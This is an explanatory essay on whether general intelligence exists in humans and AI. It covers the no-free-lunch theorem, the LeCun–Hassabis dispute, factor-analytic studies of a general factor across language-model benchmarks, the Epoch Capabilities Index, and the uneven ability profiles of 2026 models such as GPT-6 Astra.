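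The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), when he was working with an AI forecasting company. He had thought AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but now believes people often use judgement because they lack time for proper analysis. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travels.

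Google Flu Trends applied a formula to counts of searches and couldn't read that a new strain of flu had appeared. A language model can read the news and then use last week's figure, or any other simple rule that seems to fit. The model is extremely complex, but its strategy for a particular question may be simple. Gigerenzer's principle may therefore hold for formulas fitted to past data without limiting AI in general.

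The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think people are already close to the limit set by chance. In the formula for total error, most of what remains would then be noise, which no amount of intelligence can remove. We can't yet tell whether they are right, because AI has only just caught up with human forecasters.

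### The no-free-lunch theorem

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997, seems to rule out general intelligence. According to the theorem, no method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. There is also a version for learning.

The idea is easiest to see with two points, A and B, which can each have the value 0 or 1. There are only four possible functions, or ways to assign the values. Suppose a learner sees the value at A and has to predict the value at B. One rule predicts that B will be the same as A, and another predicts that it will be the opposite:

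| Value at A | Value at B | "Same" rule | "Opposite" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each rule is right for two functions out of four, and so is any other rule, such as always predicting 1. More evidence doesn't help, because if the learner has seen nine of ten points, half of the functions that match those nine have a 0 at the tenth point and half have a 1. Similarly, a search for a 1 succeeds on the first try in two of the four functions, whether it starts at A or at B.

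The theorem gives every possible function equal weight, but the problems people face are not spread evenly over all possible ones. If B has the same value as A in 90 percent of real cases, the "same" rule is right 90 percent of the time and the "opposite" rule 10 percent. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, nearly all of which look like static. No method can predict the missing dots in a typical one. Photographs are a tiny minority in which neighbouring dots usually match.

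If every function were equally likely, nobody could learn anything from experience. Humans and animals do learn, so the world must have patterns that some methods exploit better than others. A method that does well on these patterns has to do worse on other problems, but those can be random problems that nobody needs to solve. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one system that beats humans at everything they care about.

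The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions about which patterns are likely, much as Gigerenzer and Brighton argue. But these assumptions can be very broad. A preference for simple explanations, for instance, is useful in physics, medicine and detective work. Unlike the theorem, which treats all problems equally, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simple environments.

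### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that it doesn't and that humans only seem general to themselves. His main example was chess, which he said humans play badly because they can't remember enough possible sequences of moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

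Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can carry out any possible computation. He said such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

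His argument from Turing machines doesn't establish general intelligence. A 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument from human inventions is much better. Our ancestors didn't evolve to design aircraft, so the abilities they did evolve must be useful far beyond the problems they originally faced.

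LeCun and Hassabis also set different standards for general intelligence. LeCun denies that humans can do everything, but Hassabis never claimed that they could. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined artificial general intelligence as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A system could meet this standard and still do very badly on most of the problems that the no-free-lunch theorem covers.

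### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They claim that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards. They conclude that definitions of general intelligence based on human abilities are inconsistent, and that definitions covering every computable task set an unachievable standard.

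They reply to Hassabis that it makes little difference whether the brain is approximately a Turing machine, because people with finite memory, time and attention can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People feel that their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots. This is a good answer to the argument from Turing machines, but it doesn't explain how people with such narrow abilities invented aircraft.

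Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will usually beat generalists. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and add that a system with finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, would have almost none for each. The energy argument assumes that every task needs its own share, but learning arithmetic helps with physics, accounting and carpentry. They accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but note that tasks can also interfere with one another. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. They think tasks as different as protein folding and laundry should be given to separate AIs.

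That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't prevent one system from doing both. They acknowledge that a broad system might match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part. Some language models already work partly this way. Ten specialists, each competing in one event, could likewise together beat every human decathlete.

Instead of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, an AI that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and should also learn useful tasks that humans can't do at all. Their formal definition goes further and covers any task humans can do, important or not. Unlike Bostrom, who defined superintelligence by what a system can already do, they define theirs by what it can learn, though the difference would hardly matter if it learned quickly enough. Someone can therefore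 deny that intelligence is general and still expect, or even try to build, AI that surpasses humans at everything they do. LeCun's reassurance about the risks is based instead on his claim on the podcast that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

Goldfeder and colleagues also treat intelligence partly as a quantity, because they would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. But one system might learn languages faster and another chemistry, so ranking them requires deciding how much each skill counts, as with the events in a decathlon. They say that useful tasks should count, but leave open how to define usefulness.

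## Whether AI models show a general factor

Since 2023, researchers have looked for a general factor in AI models using the statistical methods that psychologists use on people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks with objective scoring, as a mental test.

A general factor among AI models can show that a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in law or programming well. Like *g*, it can't show that any individual has a single underlying mechanism, and it doesn't measure performance on tasks outside the benchmarks. Almost all the correlations between benchmark scores so far have been positive, and most studies have found one dominant factor, often stronger than the one found in humans. Researchers mainly disagree about what causes it.

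### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which they believed was the first analysis of its kind. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these explained 82 percent of the variance.

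This result is now mainly of historical interest, since the newest models tested date from January 2023. Of the 29 models, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, although a second statistical method produced much the same groups. Finding three factors does not rule out a general one. The three correlated at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22, and a general factor above them would reproduce those figures if comprehension had a loading of almost 1 on it. However, three correlations are too few to test whether such a factor exists.

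Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed all 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and found one factor that explained 85 percent of the variance. Of his 22 tests, 19 were sections of a single multiple-choice exam called MMLU. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in the journal *Intelligence*, started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after discarding those that were too similar to others. They used 12 tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and everyday reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor explained 66 percent of the variance.

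Ilić and Gignac found only one weaker factor below the general factor, for reading and knowledge together. They had expected four broad abilities there, as in the human hierarchy, but that model didn't work. They named the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have learned from their training data. Their tests couldn't settle this, because none measured reasoning about unfamiliar problems well.

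The best evidence on more recent models comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks cover science, programming, competition mathematics, following instructions and using tools. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance in scores. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

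*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of its main benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The first principal component explained 90 percent of the variance. A common factor would explain slightly less, 87.5 percent if all five benchmarks correlated equally.

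Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the lowest figure in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half of the variance, close to the human figure. Epoch AI's benchmarks were more varied than Krakauer's and included understanding videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from similar cases, so the exact share is uncertain.

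| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić (2023) | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis | 85% by one factor |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% by the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component | 90% by the first component |
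| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal component | About 50% by the first component |

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one partly to the choice of tests. A set of tests can reveal the structure of abilities only if it covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such sets for people, and AI may need different ones.

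### What can make the factor look stronger

Some of the gap in average correlation between AI models and people comes from measurement error. Random error in a test lowers its correlations with other tests, and people's scores contain more of it because people get tired, lose concentration and can answer only so many questions. Ilić and Gignac put the *reliability* of their AI tests, the share of the variance that isn't random error, at 0.97. They think the figure for the subtests of a human IQ battery is 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing the average correlation by the reliability gives an estimate of the correlation without error. This raises the average from about 0.47 to about 0.6 for people, and from 0.73 to 0.75 for AI models. Measurement error may therefore account for nearly half of the gap.

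Including similar benchmarks also strengthens the general factor. Seven of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured reading, common sense or general knowledge, and the average correlation among these seven is 0.91 in their published table. Two of the knowledge tests correlate at 0.99, so they hardly count as separate tests. The average correlation between those seven tests and the five mathematical ones is 0.64. This is a fairer measure of how far ability carries over from one kind of task to another, but it is still higher than the usual human figure. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in newer benchmarks. The median correlation between the models' rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

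Leaderboards also list many closely related models. Anyone can download a published model, train it a little further and submit the result as a new entry. If a thousand entries descend from twenty original models, the correlations are hardly more precise than they would be with twenty. The most popular originals are also counted many times, which can strengthen the factor if some of them are good at everything and others bad at everything. Ilić's share fell from 85 to 66 percent after he and Gignac removed near-duplicates, but they also changed the tests and the statistical model, so we can't tell how much of the fall the duplicates explain.

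Almost any benchmark would rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so a sample spanning many years will show strong correlations even between benchmarks with little in common. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in scores on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. To remove its effect, he calculated how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. These differences still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Models of the same age therefore also differ in general ability.

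Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in studies of language models' test scores is often a proxy for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the connection strengths a model learns in training). He proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, and which allows for measurement error. After adjusting for complexity, this statistical model fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

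Model size doesn't fully explain why test scores correlate, however. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Two tests with the average loading of 0.81 correlate at about 0.66 through the factor, and holding size constant would lower this only to about 0.57. This calculation understates the effect of size because it assumes a linear relationship, whereas ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. But even a perfect correction for size would leave differences in training data and methods.

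It is also unclear whether researchers should remove the effect of size. Release date is only a proxy for the improvements that developers make over time, whereas size may be one of the causes of the general factor. If psychologists found a property of the brain that predicted *g* and could increase it, they would call it an explanation of *g*, not a distortion. Kearns's result is a reason to doubt that the general factor is an ability separate from size, but a weaker reason to doubt that something makes models better at many tasks at once.

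Language models differ in the amount and quality of their training data, which can make their scores in different subjects correlate. A model trained on twice as much of the web has learned from more text on law, medicine and history, and will tend to be better at all three. This resembles Thomson's theory of overlapping elements. Shared training data is often listed as a distortion because most language models learn from much the same internet text, but correlations depend on differences between models, so data that every model had learned equally well would not contribute to them.

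The general factor is also a finding about general-purpose products, because almost all the systems in these studies are language models meant to be useful for many things. The studies leave out specialists such as chess programs and AlphaFold, which would score near the bottom on nearly every benchmark despite being superhuman at one task.

### Krakauer's case for specialisation

Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately on four benchmarks. The first component explained 79 percent of the variance among three models from before March 2023, 92 percent among eight from the following year, 80 percent among seven from April to September 2024, and 64 percent among four later ones. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as companies went from simply enlarging their models to training them to reason at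 length and use tools.

Four models are far too few to establish a fall to 64 percent, and Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. He has more confidence in a fall from 92 to 77 percent on five benchmarks, but this compares two groups of only seven models. He argues that release date can't explain this second fall, because the models within a period are only months apart. However, the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one six months, so release date could inflate the earlier figure more than the later one.

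The decline may also come from the benchmarks, because once the best models all score above 90 percent on a test, the differences between them are small and partly random, which lowers the correlations. Guilford's tests of university students had the same problem. When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, without dividing them into periods, the first component never explained less than 90 percent of the variance on the four benchmarks.

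Krakauer also argues that specialisation has been developing underneath the general factor. He removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was -0.24. He concludes that, apart from general ability, models improve at one thing at the expense of another. For example, knowledge trades off against programming.

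However, a short calculation that isn't in his paper shows that the average had to be close to -0.25, whether or not the models specialise. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing it is therefore nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five standardised scores. The five remainders, *e*₁ to *e*₅, must then add up to zero for every model, just as no athlete can be better than her own average in all five events of a pentathlon. A sum that is always zero has no variance. If each remainder has variance *v* and the average covariance between two of them is *c*, then:

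$$0 = \text{Var}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 + e_5) = 5v + 20c$$

(Each of the ten pairs counts twice, which gives the 20.) It follows that *c* is -*v*/4. The average correlation is *c* divided by *v*, or -1/4. For *K* benchmarks with equal weights and equal remaining variances, the formula is:

$$\text{average remaining correlation} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Random noise alone beneath the general factor would give the same average. Krakauer also observes that with four benchmarks, four of the six pairs stayed negatively correlated in two successive periods. But the average correlation for four benchmarks has to be about -0.33, so most pairs would be negatively correlated in any period.

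Only departures from the forced average are informative, and Krakauer found some large ones. After he removed the component, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at -0.80. With 19 models, chance typically shifts such a correlation by about 0.2, so these departures are probably not all due to chance. They form one pattern, in which some models are relatively better at competition mathematics and hard science, and others at school mathematics and short programs. The component that captures this pattern explains about 7 percent of the variance.

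Krakauer interprets the pattern as reasoning versus the execution of routine procedures, but it may only reflect difficulty. If models differed only in a single ability, scores on the easy benchmarks would rise early and level off as that ability increased, while scores on the hard ones would rise late. A straight-line method such as principal component analysis can't fit both curves, so its errors on the two easy benchmarks would resemble each other, as would its errors on the two hard ones.

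His significance tests don't show whether there is a second factor either. None of the seven analyses detected one, but six of them couldn't have. The test keeps a second component only if it is larger than the second component in randomly shuffled data, which for the five benchmarks means larger than 1.48. The components' sizes must add up to 5, and the first was 4.5, so the second could be at most 0.5.

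He attaches most importance to a change in the factor's meaning. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the data turns the direction defined by the five weights by 6.4 degrees, far more than any turn with four benchmarks. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, and a cosine of 1 would mean no change, so the factor is almost the same before and after DeepSeek V3 is added.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension describes most differences between models, a single number should predict a model's scores fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to be that number. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks and can compare models released years apart, even though old benchmarks become too easy for new models.

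The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, all at the same time. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score is 27 percent for a model at 130, 50 percent for a model at 140 and 73 percent for a model at 150. The method compares an old benchmark with a new one through models that have taken both. If they do much worse on the new one, the method assigns it a higher difficulty, and a good score on it then counts for more.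 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests using it to detect a sudden acceleration in progress, which might happen if AI began to automate AI research.

Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. It may revisit these reference points as it adds new models and benchmarks. Like IQ, the scale has no true zero, so the 20-point difference doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

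The index is evidence for a general factor only to the extent that it predicts scores on individual benchmarks, because the method would produce one number for each model even if the model's abilities were unrelated. Epoch AI found that the index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it examined, although the lowest was 0.46. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps to determine the index. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

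Epoch AI's 2025 analysis also found a second component, though it was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for simulated office work, operating a computer and playing Factorio, and negative weights for understanding videos, visual physics problems and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component seems to reflect Anthropic's focus on models that carry out long programming tasks.

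The grouping of one company's models at one end of the second component is better evidence of specialisation than Krakauer's average, because the method does not require it. The component's mixture of positive and negative weights means little, since any second component has to contrast some benchmarks with others.

### One ability or many separate improvements

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, and the companies with the most money and skill end up ahead on every benchmark.

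Benchmark scores would look much the same whether models have a deep general ability or their broad competence is contingent on developers training them for many kinds of task. Early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict text from the web, which is some evidence for a deep ability. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on programming didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries stronger evidence, but this isn't conclusive, because training for one industry may also help with others.

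Comparing versions of the same model is more informative than comparing different companies' products, because fewer things differ. Burnell and colleagues' data include several GPT-3 models and versions that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The further training left the three smaller models much worse at language modelling and no better at reasoning. The largest model's reasoning score rose by about three standard deviations, and its language modelling improved slightly. If the further training was the only difference, it didn't act through one general ability, because that would have moved both scores in the same direction in every model. These models are very old, though, and predicting ordinary text is no longer what most developers want from a finished product.

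Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and testing directly whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model, because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test by giving ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on patients and healthy people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as a general factor would predict. But when the pattern test used pictures, its correlation with the benchmark average was only 0.09. This picture version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles,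 among the six models with scores on both. Visual reasoning may therefore be partly separate from what most benchmarks measure. However, with only ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.7.

The real situation probably lies between Epoch AI's two worlds. Training on one task may help with tasks that share some of its parts but not with others. Even in the contingent world, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving at most things, as long as developers can pay for the data and computing power each improvement needs. In that world, though, abilities that nobody had paid to improve would tend to lag behind.

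## Uneven abilities within a single AI system

A strong general factor among AI models doesn't mean that any one model is equally good at everything. Correlations show how models compare with one another and ignore how well they all do on average. Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a test of what they remember from last week's conversations:

| | Mathematics | Memory of last week |
|---|---|---|
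| Model A | 80 | 10 |
| Model B | 90 | 20 |
| Model C | 100 | 30 |
| Average human | 50 | 90 |

Each better model scores 10 points higher on both tests, so the correlation between the tests is exactly 1 and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet even the worst model is 30 points above the average human at mathematics, and even the best is 60 points below at memory. Factor analysis can't detect the 70-point gap between each model's two scores, because it begins by subtracting each test's average. To find it, researchers have to compare the models with something outside the group, usually people.

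### Scoring AI on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison of this kind. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, makes each worth 10 points and lists tasks for each, many adapted from psychologists' tests. An AI that scored all 100 points would count as AGI.

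| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing memories, which requires, for example, recalling the plot of a film the user showed them last weekend. Users can partly make up for this by putting a whole project's documents into the model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this fails for work that builds up context over days or weeks. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, such as imagining how a shape would look when rotated.

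GPT-5 also scored zero for adaptation, but that score is doubtful. The example task for adaptation is a card-sorting test that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models, including GPT-5. More models reached the human range on this test than on the study's other two.

Adding up the points is also open to criticism. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. It proposes a family of averages instead, where *s*ᵢ is the score for ability *i* as a fraction of the maximum:

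$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more, and at 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The proposed measure combines the results for all values of *p* from -1 to 1. A forum post about it, *Coherence based measure of AGI*, gives GPT-5 a score of only 24 percent.

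GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because it scored 0 for storing memories, and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. One point for storing memories would raise the geometric mean to 49 percent, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 58 percent. Neither total is much use without the individual scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile.

The choice of abilities also matters. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from the human model, including touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensory and motor ability half the weight, so a chatbot with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the ten abilities' origin in older research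 as a strength, because no company can pass by picking a favourable subset afterwards. But it notes that the score doesn't require abilities to transfer to new conditions. The ten abilities also come from correlations among people, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't find the human set of broad abilities in AI models.

### GPT-6 Astra and other models in late 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues' website still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. There are plenty of results from other tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

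| Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval (research calculations in physics) | 98 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) | 62.7 or 99.9 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6 |
| Epoch AI's own staff tasks | 65 |
| Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) | 59.3 |
| AutomationBench (office processes) | 41.4 |

Four of these figures, including the two lowest, come from *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site. 吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat humans when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked, but often fails at long processes with vague goals. A score of 41 on one test may be harder to achieve than 98 on another, so the percentages alone can't establish this conclusion, and comparisons with people are more informative.

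The comparison is clearest in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its correct answers seemed wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Without web access it still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the research literature. No physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, because they come from so many specialities.

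However, all 50 problems apply known techniques. Chandra and colleagues find that current systems are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting. When asked for new problems, the systems dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers say these are impressions from experience that they can't quantify.

Inventing a method also seems harder for AI systems than applying one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI systems had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. This result covers only one technique and comes from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may not last, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in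 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the abilities that AI research needs.

AI's results on ordinary office work are mixed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks such as graphic design and planning research, using the standards Epoch AI applies to its own staff. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65 percent. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial.

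Reliability is another weakness. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if 80 percent is required. The same article describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

Many models also guess when they don't know a fact. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero points for avoiding invented facts. Newer models differ widely on AA-Omniscience, a test of such guessing from the firm Artificial Analysis, so frequent guessing is avoidable.

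### Gaps that have closed

Some weaknesses have disappeared very quickly. Early scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 were very low, but Astra now scores close to 100 percent. Programming has improved similarly, at least on the well-defined problems in the SWE-Bench benchmark. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as high as errors in the test allow. Google's models have also caught up on algebra puzzles in pictures.

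ARC-AGI-3, which was supposed to show a lasting gap in AI abilities, puts a player into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. In spring 2026, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. A few months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. In the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

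Part of the earlier failure had little to do with reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics but scored badly on the games. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and summarise long histories.

Long-term memory is still a weakness. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that Astra lost whatever it learned from the games when each run ended. Physical skill is another weakness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives manual dexterity as an example of something difficult for AI systems but easy for ordinary people.

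### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think we should expect such profiles. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They describe human intelligence as "familiar" and AI intelligence as "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which surpass humans in some areas and fall far below them in others.

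A bizarre mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks high general ability. Image-recognition programs can misclassify a picture after changes too small for people to see, but people fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they are unintelligent. A high score on one kind of test also doesn't show that a system is good at other things. Skill at IQ puzzles may go with wider abilities in humans, but it needn't in AI systems.

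The comparison with illusions works for isolated mistakes but is less helpful when mistakes are frequent or serious. A shop manager who keeps making errors like forgetting the rent is bad at running a shop, however good he is at physics.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject any single scale of intelligence, because there is no objective way to decide how much each ability should count. Their argument holds for systems with different strengths, but a system that is at least as good as another at everything, and better at something, ranks higher whatever the weights. With web access, Astra solved every physics problem that any of the other four systems solved, and several that none of them did, so it scores highest under any weighting of those 50 problems. Astra and a competent shopkeeper can't be ranked this way, because each is better than the other at some things.

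### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In a 2026 Comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for the university, they look for breadth across subjects and real competence in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no human has, or a humanlike way of thinking.

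Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues thought that models had reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third. AI has since moved towards the third level in mathematics, notably by solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

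They answer the objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories too. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence.

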